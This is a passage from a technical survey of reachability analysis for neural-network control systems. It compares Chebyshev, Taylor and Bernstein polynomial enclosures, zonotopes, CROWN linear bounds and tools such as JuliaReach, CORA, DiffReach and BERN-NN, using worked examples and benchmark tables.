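At degree 4, Chebyshev points make the derivative-based remainder 16 times smaller, but the initial sets are at most 1.67 times wider. This is partly because the remainder grows with the fifth power of the range's width, so a range 16^(1/5) ≈ 1.74 times as wide cancels the reduction. TORA with a tanh controller comes close to this factor of 1.74.

For the other systems, Xie and Alanwar blame the way their program stores remainders. It puts them into an axis-aligned box at every step, which causes the wrapping effect whichever polynomial it uses. In the oscillator with the sigmoid switch, sampled trajectories stayed within a region at most 1 wide and eventually converged to a point, but at degree 8 and above, both versions' enclosures exploded once the box was about 1 wide. Rotated coordinates, as in QR preconditioning, might remove this limit, but Xie and Alanwar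 leave that to future work.

Tests on networks without a plant show a similar loss. On single tanh layers with random weights, the Taylor enclosure was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev one when the neurons' inputs had a half-width of 0.5, 3.1 times at a half-width of 2, and 46 times at a half-width of 6. After two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3.

The measured advantage of Chebyshev over Taylor polynomials also depends on how tight the Taylor remainders are. In Xie and Alanwar's first runs, the Taylor remainders for sigmoid functions were 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors, and the Chebyshev version could handle initial sets 1.33 to 1.38 times as wide as the Taylor version could. After they gave the Taylor version better bounds, this ratio fell to between 1.09 and 1.22. A comparison with an existing tool that uses looser Taylor remainders could therefore overstate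 the benefit of changing the polynomial.

### ReLU and softmax

The ellipse bound does not apply to ReLU when the input range contains 0, because every ellipse around the range then contains ReLU's kink. Chebyshev interpolation still converges, but slowly. The online text *Chebyshev approximation* gives an error bound of 8/(π(N − 1)) for |z| on [−1, 1]. ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2, so its error is at most half of that. This is a better rate than the Bernstein polynomial's 1/√N, but even the best polynomial has an error of about 0.14/N, and tools rarely use high degrees. Xie and Alanwar found no gain on a benchmark with a ReLU controller, and on single ReLU layers the Chebyshev version did slightly worse than the Taylor version.

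Softmax, which converts a list of scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1, can benefit. A controller might use it to blend the outputs of several simpler controllers. The first weight is 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁) + … + e^(sₙ − s₁)), but enclosing this formula directly can fail on wide sets, because the enclosure of the denominator may include 0. Xie and Alanwar instead write the weight as

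sigmoid(−log(e^(s₂ − s₁) + … + e^(sₙ − s₁))).

They build the logarithm from the one-variable function softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), using the identity log(e^a + e^b) = a + softplus(b − a). Every step is then an addition, a subtraction or a one-variable function whose nearest singularities are ±iπ, so the same remainder bounds apply. Keeping the weights as polynomials in shared variables also preserves the dependency between them, which helps prove that one weight remains the largest.

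In a test with three scores, the same weight stays the largest as long as no score changes by more than 0.750. Interval arithmetic could prove this for changes of up to 0.456, Taylor polynomials of degree 4 for 0.610, and Chebyshev polynomials of degree 4 for 0.622. A Chebyshev polynomial of degree 1 reached 0.614, slightly more than a Taylor polynomial of degree 8.

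## Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes or linear bounds for the network

Taylor, Bernstein and Chebyshev polynomials require a tool to multiply polynomials in many variables inside every neuron. Several tools avoid this by using Taylor models only for the plant and a linear enclosure for the network. The plant has a few smooth equations, and a Taylor model captures their curvature well. A linear enclosure suits the network, even with hundreds of neurons, because each neuron computes a weighted sum, which the enclosure represents exactly, and then applies a one-variable function that is often nearly linear over its input range.

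Zonotopes can take far less computation than polynomials. For the 12-state quadrotor controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, passing a zonotope through the network takes about a million multiplications. With order-4 polynomials, multiplying two polynomials just once per neuron can take more than 600 million. Zonotopes also work on networks far larger than current controllers. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, used them to check how a network with 88,500 hidden neurons responds to small changes in its input, which took 133 seconds on average.

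In every control step, the tool must convert the state's Taylor model into a form that the network analysis accepts, then convert the resulting control input back into a Taylor model. These conversions are the difficulty, because each one can discard dependencies, and the errors this causes accumulate over successive steps.

### Passing a zonotope through the network

A zonotope consists of a centre c and vectors g₁, …, gₚ, known as generators. It contains all points

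c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ

whose coefficients ζ lie in [−1, 1]. Two quantities that share a coefficient are linked, just like two Taylor models that share a variable.

A layer's weights W and biases b turn the centre into Wc + b and each generator g into Wg. This step is exact. An activation function bends the set, so the tool replaces it with a straight line plus an error. For a ReLU neuron whose input z has a range [l, h] that contains 0, the replacement is

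ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe, with λ = h/(h − l) and μ = −λl/2,

where e is a new coefficient in [−1, 1]. On [−1, 1] this gives 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e, the same band as POLAR-Express's ReLU rule at degree 1. A neuron whose range does not contain 0 needs no error term.

For sigmoid and tanh, λ can be the smaller of the function's slopes at the two ends of the range. The function is then at least as steep as the line throughout the range, so the function minus the line never decreases, and its values at the two ends give the error. For a sigmoid on [−1, 1], the slope is 0.197 and the error is ±0.034.

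The small network u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows what happens to these errors. It equals x exactly, because one of its two neurons is always zero. For x in [−1, 1], the neurons become

0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁ and −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂,

and their difference is u = x + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂. The zonotope recovers the correct slope, with an error of up to 0.5.

Each error term keeps its own coefficient through all later layers, so errors from the same neuron can cancel. Zonotope propagation therefore behaves like an order-1 Taylor model with symbolic remainders. Each neuron that needs an error term adds one generator, which is modest growth compared with that of a high-order polynomial.

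### JuliaReach's algorithm

Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, designed a handover that works with almost any analysis of the plant and the network, as long as one accepts Taylor models and the other zonotopes. They implemented it in JuliaReach. In each control step, the tool does the following:

1. It evaluates the state's Taylor model at the time of the reading and encloses it in a zonotope.
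2. It passes this zonotope through the network.
3. It simplifies the resulting zonotope and converts it into a Taylor model of the control input.
4. It combines this model with the state's existing Taylor model and encloses the plant's motion until the next reading.

For n state variables, the zonotope in step 1 has n generators that hold the linear coefficients of the Taylor model and n more that each point along one axis. These last n generators form a box that encloses the remainder and the range of all nonlinear terms.

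Take a state s = x + 0.2x², where x is an initial-state variable in [−1, 1]. The linear part x becomes a generator of length 1. The term 0.2x² ranges over [0, 0.2], so it becomes a shift of 0.1 and a generator of length 0.1. The zonotope is

0.1 + ζ₁ + 0.1ζ₂,

with range [−1, 1.2]. The true range of s is [−0.8, 1.2]. The lower end is too low because the zonotope allows the linear term to be −1 while the quadratic term is 0, although the quadratic term is 0.2 whenever x = −1.

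Converting such a zonotope back into a Taylor model is exact. The first group of generators supplies the linear coefficients, and the box becomes the remainder. The example becomes 0.1 + w + [−0.1, 0.1], with w in [−1, 1], which describes the same set as the zonotope but does not restore the lost curvature. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses the same idea to prove formally that a zonotope encloses a Taylor model, rewriting the remainder as additional coefficients between −1 and 1.

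These Taylor models generally cannot represent a zonotope with more generators exactly. The network's output zonotope can have hundreds of generators even with only a few control inputs. Step 3 therefore reduces this zonotope to m general generators and a box, where m is the number of control inputs.

### Which dependencies survive

The conversion in step 1 preserves linear relationships between the state variables, which a box would discard. The information it loses affects only the network's input, because step 4 reuses the state's original Taylor model, including its nonlinear terms. Schilling and colleagues regard this reuse as one of their two main ideas. An analysis that rebuilt the state from a box in every control step would suffer from the wrapping effect.

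The reuse matters less if the state's model has no nonlinear terms. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach kept only first-order terms in the initial state in every competition run for which they list this setting, and used order 3 or 5 only for time. The remainder therefore already contained the curvature of the plant's motion before any conversion.

The network's output zonotope still links the control input to the state, because some of its coefficients come from the state. The published algorithm loses this link because it describes the control input with m separate variables. It keeps the links between several control inputs at least partly, but with a single control input, only a range remains.

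The halving controller u = −0.5s shows how much this can widen the enclosure. Its output zonotope becomes −0.05 − 0.5w + [−0.05, 0.05], where w is a separate variable, with range [−0.6, 0.5]. Adding it to the state puts the next state s + u in [−1.4, 1.7]. The true next state, 0.5s, lies in [−0.4, 0.6].

JuliaReach's results are better than this example suggests. TORA has only one control input, and in the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, passing ranges between the tools made the enclosure useless after two control steps. JuliaReach proves TORA's specification over 20 control steps, starting from boxes at least twice as wide as that experiment's initial set. Reusing the state's Taylor model probably explains part of the difference, since it avoids boxing a rotating set. The program may also preserve more of the link than its published description indicates.

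This uncertainty may be why researchers disagree on whether JuliaReach is a function method or a range method. JuliaReach encloses the plant's motion as a function of the initial state, but the published handover does not enclose the control input this way.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) says that zonotopes with this structure only partly remedy the loss of dependencies between tools. Its alternative attaches a permanent symbol to every generator and uses the same symbols for the plant and the controller, which preserves the linear dependencies between them. The tool limits computation by reducing the number of symbols. The method applies to discrete-time plants, so it doesn't have to enclose the solution of a differential equation.

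### How JuliaReach compared with Sherlock

Schilling and colleagues tested their algorithm on problems from the 2021 competition, all with ReLU controllers. They report that JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse every problem in that competition. The table compares its running times with those of Sherlock, which fits a polynomial to the whole network. "Stopped" means that Sherlock's enclosure diverged before the end.

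| Problem | States | Hidden layers | Control inputs | Control steps | Sherlock | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 2 | 50 | 526 s | 93 s |
| TORA | 4 | 3 × 100 | 1 | 20 | 30 s | 2,040 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 1 | 50 | 4 s | 1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 1 | 20 | 1 s | 1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2 × 25 | 2 | 20 | stopped after 6 s | 4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 6 | 20 | stopped after 169 s | 29 s |

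Because Sherlock requires a ReLU in the output layer as well, the researchers changed the controllers for the last four problems. The changed controllers no longer satisfy the original specifications, so these rows compare only the enclosures and the running times.

Sherlock has to repeat its analysis for each control input and uses an approximate method when there is more than one, which is why it performs poorly on the double pendulum and the airplane. JuliaReach handles all control inputs in one pass. Its enclosure was also tighter on the single pendulum, which has one control input.

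On TORA, by contrast, JuliaReach had to split the initial set into many boxes and took 68 times as long as Sherlock. Schilling and colleagues attribute this to coarse results from the zonotope analysis of the network. JuliaReach's weak link between state and control input could also contribute, since Sherlock's polynomial preserves this dependence.

The unicycle must reach its target within 10 seconds. In simulations it gets there only at the last moment, which leaves the analysis little room for error. Without splitting, JuliaReach proved that three of the four state variables end in the target and narrowly failed to prove it for the fourth. It proved all four with splitting, which Sherlock did not need. NNV used a plant analysis that treats each set it receives as new. Its enclosure widened quickly, and it ran out of memory before the end.

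### Linear bounds from the output backwards

CROWN computes one linear function below the network's output and one above it. It works backward from the output to the input instead of carrying a set forward. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in a tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

For a ReLU neuron with input range [l, h], where l < 0 < h, the upper line is h(z − l)/(h − l), as in the zonotope. The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Choosing α = h/(h − l) makes the two lines parallel and reproduces the zonotope's error term.

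CROWN first writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and CROWN repeats this step until it reaches the network's input. For the lower bound, it swaps the upper and lower lines. One pass takes about as long as computing the network's gradient.

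The lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, so CROWN needs these ranges first. It can compute them by treating each neuron in turn as the output of a smaller network. This takes extra passes but usually gives much tighter ranges than interval arithmetic.

For u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], using the same α for both neurons, the procedure gives

(0.5 + α)x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ (0.5 + α)x + 0.5.

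With α = 0.5, this is the zonotope's result, x ± 0.5, with range [−1.5, 1.5]. With α = 0, it is 0.5x ± 0.5, with range [−1, 1], which is the true range of u. CROWN can therefore choose each neuron's line according to how later layers use its output, whereas a zonotope method fixes the line before processing those layers.

A tool that adjusts α only to narrow the network's output range could make the closed-loop enclosure wider. Suppose the plant's next state is x − u, which is always 0 for this controller. The enclosure with α = 0 puts the next state in [−1, 1], whereas the one with α = 0.5 puts it in [−0.5, 0.5]. The second has a wider output range but the correct slope, so the linear parts of x and u cancel.

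### CROWN-Reach

CROWN-Reach, developed by Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, combines linear bounds on the network with Flow\*'s Taylor models of the plant. The bounds come from CROWN or α-CROWN, a variant that optimises α. Sasaki and colleagues describe the combination as symbolic. The tool computes the network's bounds on a GPU and the Taylor models on several CPU threads. It also splits the initial set and searches for violations by simulation. A paper detailing the algorithm was still in preparation at the time of the 2026 competition.

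Substituting the state's Taylor model into the linear bounds makes the control input a function of the same initial-state variables as the state. The two bounds usually have different slopes, however, while a Taylor model has a single polynomial. One solution is to use the average of the two linear functions and put half the gap between them into the remainder. For example, suppose that for s in [−1, 1], the bounds are

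−0.6s − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.4s + 0.1.

The average is −0.5s, and half the gap is 0.1s + 0.1, which is at most 0.2. The control input therefore lies in −0.5s + [−0.2, 0.2].

The state can be a nonlinear polynomial in the initial variables even when the bounds on the network are linear. For s = x + 0.2x² and the halving controller, the lower and upper bounds are both −0.5s. Substituting the state's full polynomial gives u = −0.5x − 0.1x², so the next state is 0.5x + 0.1x², with the exact range [−0.4, 0.6]. The remainder has to cover only the network's nonlinearity, which is zero for this controller.

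Shen and Chou are more critical of the interface, writing that earlier combinations, including CROWN-Reach, typically convert Taylor models into intervals before applying CROWN and so lose linear dependencies. The two accounts are compatible if CROWN-Reach uses the intervals only as the region over which CROWN's bounds must hold. The bounds would then be looser than necessary, because the box they are computed over includes combinations of state variables that never occur, but the control input would still depend on the state.

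Another option is for the two programs to exchange only ranges. Wang and colleagues combined Flow\* and α,β-CROWN in this way to represent pure range methods in their comparison. CROWN-Reach is also based on the verifier α,β-CROWN, but the results of this range-only combination are weak evidence of how CROWN-Reach performs.

### Fixed-size Taylor models for graphics processors

To suit the fixed-size matrix operations of graphics processors, Shen and Chou limit every Taylor model in their tool, DiffReach, to the form

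c + Az + I,

where z contains the initial-state variables and time, A is a matrix and I is the remainder. An optional extra term, the product of time and a linear function of z, captures a little of the curvature. For the 12-state quadrotor, the linear form has 168 coefficients. Full order-3 polynomials in the same variables could have 6,720.

The plant analysis uses the same Picard operator as other Taylor model tools, together with preconditioning and symbolic remainders to limit the wrapping effect. At each reading, DiffReach passes the state's Taylor model to CROWN without first enclosing the state in a box:

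1. It writes the state as c + Az + r, where r is anywhere in the remainder I.
2. It treats this formula as an additional first layer of the network, so that the network's inputs are now z and r. Both range over boxes, as CROWN requires.
3. It runs CROWN with the condition that the lower and upper bounds have the same slopes. The bounds then have the form Pz + Qr + b, with one value of b for the lower bound and another for the upper.
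4. It keeps Pz as the linear part of the control input's model and puts the range of Qr and the gap between the two values of b into the remainder.

The control input and the state share the variables z, so their linear parts can cancel. Step 4 removes the link between the remainder and the control input, much as POLAR's network analysis does at its output. If the state's model contains the optional extra term, the tool replaces it with an interval before running CROWN.

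In the running example, DiffReach's linear form stores the state x + 0.2x² as 0.1 + x + [−0.1, 0.1]. The control input becomes −0.05 − 0.5x + [−0.05, 0.05], and the next state lies in

0.05 + 0.5x + [−0.15, 0.15],

or between −0.6 and 0.7. This is wider than the exact range [−0.4, 0.6] because the state's curvature is in the remainder, but much narrower than the [−1.4, 1.7] that results from giving the control input its own variable.

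### How fast and how tight the fixed form is

Shen and Chou ran their tests on an NVIDIA RTX 4090. They enclosed ten time steps from 128 initial sets for a network that predicts a plant's next state and has three hidden layers of 96 neurons. DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as ordinary CROWN. Its enclosures were slightly wider because CROWN propagated its bounds through all ten steps together, while DiffReach handled each step separately.

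For the quadrotor's differential equations, DiffReach computed much tighter enclosures than immrax, which also runs on graphics processors and propagates intervals. Immrax was slightly faster, but its enclosure became infinite in up to 95% of cases.

Two further tests used larger plants and compared the enclosures with 100,000 sampled trajectories. In a swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, the enclosure of the positions after 100 time steps was on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled set. The computation took 0.20 seconds, versus 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the enclosure of the arm's tip was 1.8 times as wide as the samples in one direction and twice as wide in the other. Neither test's description mentions a neural controller, so the tests probably measure only how well the plant analysis scales.

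Long runs with a neural controller were harder to enclose tightly. Shen and Chou divided the volume of the enclosure by that of densely sampled states. For the quadrotor, the median ratio was 1.9 over the standard time span and 18.6 over a span five times as long. The second figure is optimistic because it leaves out the 42% of runs with infinite enclosures. Splitting the initial set reduced both numbers but did not eliminate the infinite enclosures.

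These tests show that the fixed form is fast and improves on intervals. Shen and Chou did not run CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach or POLAR on the same problems, so the tests do not measure how much tightness the fixed form loses compared with higher-order Taylor models.

### What a straight line leaves out

A linear enclosure keeps the first-order dependency of the control input on the state and puts all of the network's curvature into the remainder. Polynomial propagation can keep some of this curvature, but its proven remainder is not always smaller. The table illustrates this for the controller u = 2 − 4·sigmoid(2x), which equals −2·tanh(x), by comparing the error of the best straight line with the proven remainder of the order-3 Taylor polynomial.

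| Range of x | Best straight line | Order-3 Taylor polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.1, 0.1] | ±0.00017 | ±0.000013 |
| [−0.25, 0.25] | ±0.0025 | ±0.0011 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | ±0.0185 | ±0.0213 |
| [−1, 1] | ±0.109 | ±0.34 |

The Taylor cubic is far more accurate than the straight line on narrow ranges. It is less accurate on wide ranges because it matches the function only at the midpoint, while the line's slope depends on the whole range. For the ranges in the table, the line is no longer more accurate if the cubic is fitted at Chebyshev points instead.

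Tools do not always find the best line, either. The zonotope rule for sigmoid uses the slope at the ends of the range, which gives an error of ±0.138 on [−0.5, 0.5], more than seven times that of the best line. CROWN allows a wider choice of lines, but DiffReach partly restricts this choice by requiring equal slopes.

Using a linear enclosure instead of a polynomial one loses less accuracy for ReLU networks. On [−1, 1], the best linear approximation of ReLU has an error of ±0.25, compared with ±0.125 for POLAR-Express's degree-2 polynomial.

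Shrinking the initial set reduces the error of a polynomial enclosure by a larger factor than that of a linear one. For a sigmoid neuron whose input range is not centred on 0, halving the range reduces the error of the best line by a factor of about 4 and that of an order-3 Taylor polynomial by about 16. Linear methods must therefore split the initial set into more pieces to reach the same remainder, but each piece takes less computation and a graphics processor can analyse many at once.

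## Polynomial zonotopes and Bernstein bounds on the network

A zonotope tracks which errors come from the same neuron, so they can cancel later, but its sides are flat. A Taylor model can represent curved sets, but it stores its remainder as a box. A polynomial zonotope can represent curved sets and also track errors. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant, so it avoids the conversions that make JuliaReach lose dependencies.

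### One set for curvature and errors

A polynomial zonotope has a centre c and contains all points

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ ⋯ αₚ^Eₚᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼvⱼ,

where every α and β ranges over [−1, 1] and the exponents E are whole numbers. The vectors gᵢ are the dependent generators. One factor α can appear in several of their terms, raised to a power or multiplied by other factors. Each β appears in only one term, so the independent generators vⱼ form an ordinary zonotope. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the example

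(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁.

Any Taylor model whose variables range over [−1, 1] converts exactly to a polynomial zonotope. Its variables become the factors α, and its remainder becomes a shift of the centre and one independent generator along each axis. For example, x + 0.2x² + [−0.1, 0.3] becomes 0.1 + α + 0.2α² + 0.2β. Converting back can lose precision because independent generators may point in any direction, whereas a Taylor model's remainder is a box.

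CORA stores the state and input as one set with shared factors, so it finds the exact range of the next state, [−0.4, 0.6], for the state x + 0.2x² and the halving controller from the previous section. CORA treats the input as an extra state, as *POLAR* does, and replaces the plant's equations with polynomials and error bounds.

### Passing the set through a layer

CORA applies a layer's weights exactly, as with an ordinary zonotope. It then needs the range [l, h] of each neuron's input. A term whose exponents are all even lies between 0 and its coefficient, and any other term lies between plus and minus its coefficient. Adding these ranges is fast but ignores factors that the terms share. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, give the example α₁ − α₁α₂², whose true range is [−1, 1] but whose range computed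 this way is [−2, 2].

CORA then replaces the activation function with a low-degree polynomial, usually a quadratic. For a ReLU neuron whose range contains 0, one choice is

q(z) = h(z − l)² / (h − l)²,

which equals 0 at l, where it is also flat, and equals h at the upper end. On [−1, 1] this is the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial, with an error of ±0.125 after centring. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the formula is less accurate when one end is much further from 0 than the other. On [−1, 9], its error is ±0.93, twice that of the ordinary zonotope's straight line. For sigmoid and tanh, they found that a least-squares fit to ten samples usually gives tighter results than a Taylor polynomial.

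For ReLU, CORA finds the exact error by checking each side of 0 separately. For sigmoid and tanh, it bounds the error from samples, much as ReachNN does, with a precision of 0.001. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope can equal the graph of a sigmoid over an interval, so some error is unavoidable at any degree. Their Chebyshev method changes only the polynomial used in this step.

Finally, CORA substitutes the set into the quadratic and adds the error as a new independent generator. Products of the α factors stay exact. A product that involves a β becomes a new independent term and loses its link to the original factors. But all neurons in the layer share this term, so its effects on different neurons can still cancel.

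Kochdumper and colleagues compared enclosures for random networks with 50 hidden neurons and found polynomial zonotopes more precise than Taylor models. They attribute the difference to both the zonotope-shaped remainder and the regression polynomials, but did not test the two separately.

### Limiting the number of terms

Squaring a polynomial with 20 dependent terms and adding its linear part can produce 230 terms, and the next layer squares them again. Some of these terms have the same exponents and can be merged. Ladner and Althoff's example substitutes 1 + α + 2α² into x + x². This first produces ten non-constant terms, which merge into four:

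2 + 3α + 7α² + 4α³ + 4α⁴.

Searching for matching terms can take longer than the multiplication itself. Ladner and Althoff sort the terms once and keep them sorted, which saves a factor roughly equal to the polynomial's degree.

Merging adds no error, but it doesn't remove enough terms for deep networks. CORA therefore also uses order reduction, which encloses the smallest generators in a box. This adds one independent generator per axis and discards the dependencies of the enclosed generators. The higher the degree of the next layer's polynomials, the fewer terms the tool can keep. With a limit of one million terms after the layer, Ladner and Althoff's rule allows about 1,000 terms before a quadratic layer, 100 before a cubic one and 16 before one of degree 5. Raising the degree can therefore make the enclosure worse, and in some of their tests order reduction eventually made the sets grow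 uncontrollably.

### Raising the degree only where it matters

Linear approximations add no products and are often accurate enough. Ladner and Althoff's algorithm starts with degree 1 everywhere and raises it only if the proof fails:

1. It computes the network's output set and stops if this set avoids the unsafe outputs.
2. It multiplies each neuron's approximation error by the neuron's sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small change in its input affects the network's output.
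3. It picks the layer with the largest combined score and raises the degree of all its neurons by one.
4. It repeats the computation, using the tightest input range found so far for each neuron.

A neuron with an error of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 2 gets a higher score than one with an error of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.1. The algorithm refines whole layers because the highest degree in a layer determines the number of terms, so leaving some neurons at a lower degree saves little. Reusing ranges helps because the first, linear pass can compute the range of each linear enclosure exactly, while later passes may overestimate ranges by ignoring shared factors.

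Ladner and Althoff tested six scoring rules on 70 random sigmoid networks of different depths. Multiplying error by sensitivity gave the tightest result on 53 of them, but on only one of the ten shallowest. On deep networks, the algorithm was up to a thousand times as fast as refining every neuron in each round without reusing ranges.

For the closed-loop 12-state quadrotor, the enclosure grew uncontrollably after a few time steps when every layer used a linear approximation. Using a quadratic approximation in the first hidden layer was enough to prove the specification, which took 296 seconds compared with 1,533 for POLAR. The algorithm chose the degrees using the initial set and kept them for the whole run.

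Kochdumper and colleagues' earlier version, without automatic refinement, was fast on smaller problems. It took 13 seconds for TORA with a ReLU controller, compared with published times of 30 seconds for Sherlock and 2,040 seconds for JuliaReach. The other tools' times came from different computers, so small differences mean little. The earlier version failed on ReachNN's plant 2 with a tanh controller, a problem that POLAR verified in 3 seconds. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA still used polynomial zonotopes and automatic refinement in the 2026 competition.

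*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* uses symbolic polynotopes, which are closely related to polynomial zonotopes. Polynotopes extend symbolic zonotopes from linear to polynomial expressions in the same permanent symbols. They enclose activation functions more tightly than symbolic zonotopes but require more computation.

### Reading a range from Bernstein coefficients

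Polynomial zonotopes can have loose range bounds even when the set itself is exact. *BERN-NN* avoids part of this problem by storing polynomials in Bernstein form. Any polynomial of degree n can be written with the Bernstein formula from earlier sections by replacing the sampled function values with suitable numbers c₀, …, cₙ, called its Bernstein coefficients. The coin-flip probabilities that multiply these coefficients add up to 1, so the polynomial's value is a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest.

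Chen's example x − x² on [−1, 1] becomes −2 + 6t − 4t² on [0, 1] with the substitution t = (x + 1)/2. A quadratic a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² has Bernstein coefficients a₀, a₀ + a₁/2 and a₀ + a₁ + a₂, which here are −2, 1 and 0. Their minimum and maximum give the bound [−2, 1], while the exact range is [−2, 0.25].

This bound is no better than the one from interval arithmetic, but it improves quickly when the domain is divided. Averaging neighbouring coefficients gives −2, −0.5, 0 for the left half and 0, 0.5, 0 for the right, which lowers the upper bound to 0.5. Halving both pieces lowers it to the exact maximum, 0.25. Interval arithmetic on the same four pieces still gives 0.75.

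The coefficients must be the polynomial's Bernstein coefficients, not its sampled values. For example, x − x² takes the values −2, 0 and 0 at −1, 0 and 1, and using these as coefficients would wrongly give a maximum value of 0. *BERN-NN* defines coefficients by such sampled values in its general formula. This should not affect the algorithm's result, because it starts with linear functions, for which the two definitions agree, and its rules for sums and products keep the coefficients exact.

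### A polynomial below and one above

For each neuron in a ReLU network, BERN-NN computes a lower and an upper polynomial in the network's inputs. It bounds ReLU above by its Bernstein polynomial p and below by p − p(0), the same bounds that POLAR-Express uses. It then substitutes the lower polynomial of the neuron's input into the lower bound on ReLU, and the upper polynomial into the upper bound. As in CROWN, a negative weight swaps the two bounds.

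For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], degree-2 polynomials give the bounds x − 0.25 and x + 0.25. The zonotope's error is twice as large, at ±0.5.

BERN-NN stores each polynomial's coefficients in a grid with one dimension per network input. This suits graphics processors, but the grid grows quickly. When quadratics approximate the activations, three hidden layers produce polynomials of degree 8 in each input. With n inputs, each polynomial has 9ⁿ coefficients, which is about 530,000 for six inputs and 280 billion for twelve. The tool can limit this growth by replacing the polynomials with linear ones every few layers, but this reduces precision.

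In 2022, its developers compared single passes through six controllers from *POLAR*'s benchmarks, using input boxes centred at 0 with half-widths from 1 to 3. The table shows the average gap between the lower and upper bounds.

| Controller | Inputs | Symbolic intervals | α-CROWN | BERN-NN | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 52 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 19 |
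| 4 | 3 | 9.4 | 17 | 6.2 | 33 |
| 5 | 3 | 53 | 78 | 36 | 433 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.0 |

BERN-NN had the smallest gap on five controllers. It was faster than α-CROWN on all but the fifth, where it took 42 seconds and α-CROWN took 4. POLAR was faster than both on most controllers, but its bounds were much looser.

The comparison probably understates what α-CROWN can do. It did worse than the simpler symbolic intervals on four controllers, perhaps because it adjusts its lines to narrow the output range rather than the average gap. The boxes were also much wider than the sets in most closed-loop benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence of which method would work best there.

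*BERN-NN* would need several additions to handle a closed loop. It starts from a box of inputs, but after the first control step the state is a polynomial in the initial state plus a remainder. The tool would have to accept that form and return the control input in the same variables. It could merge its two output polynomials into one Taylor model, in the same way that CROWN's two linear bounds are merged. A plant solver would then have to carry the result to the next reading.

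### Networks with polynomial activations

Another way to avoid approximation errors is to train a network whose activation functions are already polynomials. DeepBern-Nets, which Khedr and Shoukry introduced in 2024, use Bernstein polynomials with separate coefficients for each neuron. A Taylor model or polynomial zonotope could pass through such an activation without an added error interval.

Composing the layers exactly is still impractical because the degrees multiply from layer to layer, so existing tools simplify the activations again. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) encloses each activation between two lines parallel to the chord between its end points. It computes the lines' offsets from the Bernstein coefficients of the difference between the activation and the chord.

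For the example activation x − x² on [−1, 1], the bounding lines have slope 1. Subtracting x from the activation leaves −x², whose Bernstein coefficients are −1, 1 and −1, so the bounds are x − 1 and x + 1. The upper bound is too high because −x² never exceeds 0. BernBRS therefore computes the coefficients separately on each half of the interval, which in this example gives the exact offsets, −1 and 0. The remaining error comes from the activation's curvature, and halving the neuron's input range cuts it to about a quarter.

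BernBRS uses these bounds for backward reachability, which means finding the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. It computes an inner set that contains only such inputs and an outer set that contains all of them. Where the bounds can't decide whether inputs qualify, it finds the neurons that contribute most to the gap between the network's lower and upper bounds. Each contribution is the neuron's sensitivity times the distance between its two lines, much like Ladner and Althoff's score. BernBRS then splits either a neuron's range or the input box, whichever should reduce the gap more.

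Albool and Shoukry found no violations of either guarantee in 859 trials on small networks with two inputs. They also tested image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, using boxes in which about half the inputs led to the target. The inner set covered on average between 43% and 85% of the true set for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, but only between 2% and 48% for four layers of 500 neurons and slightly larger boxes.

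A method based on CROWN, given about the same amount of time, found no inner set in any of the 108 runs, and in 105 of them its outer set was the whole box. Albool and Shoukry had to adapt this baseline to Bernstein activations themselves. They left out two newer methods, INVPROP and PREMAP, because the published versions handle only ReLU networks.

The test closest to a closed loop used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. Albool and Shoukry linearized the simulator along recorded runs that ended in a fall and merged up to 20 steps of robot and controller into a single network with 40 layers. BernBRS then computed which starting states lead to a fall in this linearized model. The results are not proofs about the simulator itself, because the method does not bound the linearization error. A Taylor model solver could bound this error for plants with smooth equations,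 but HalfCheetah's contacts with the ground would make this difficult.

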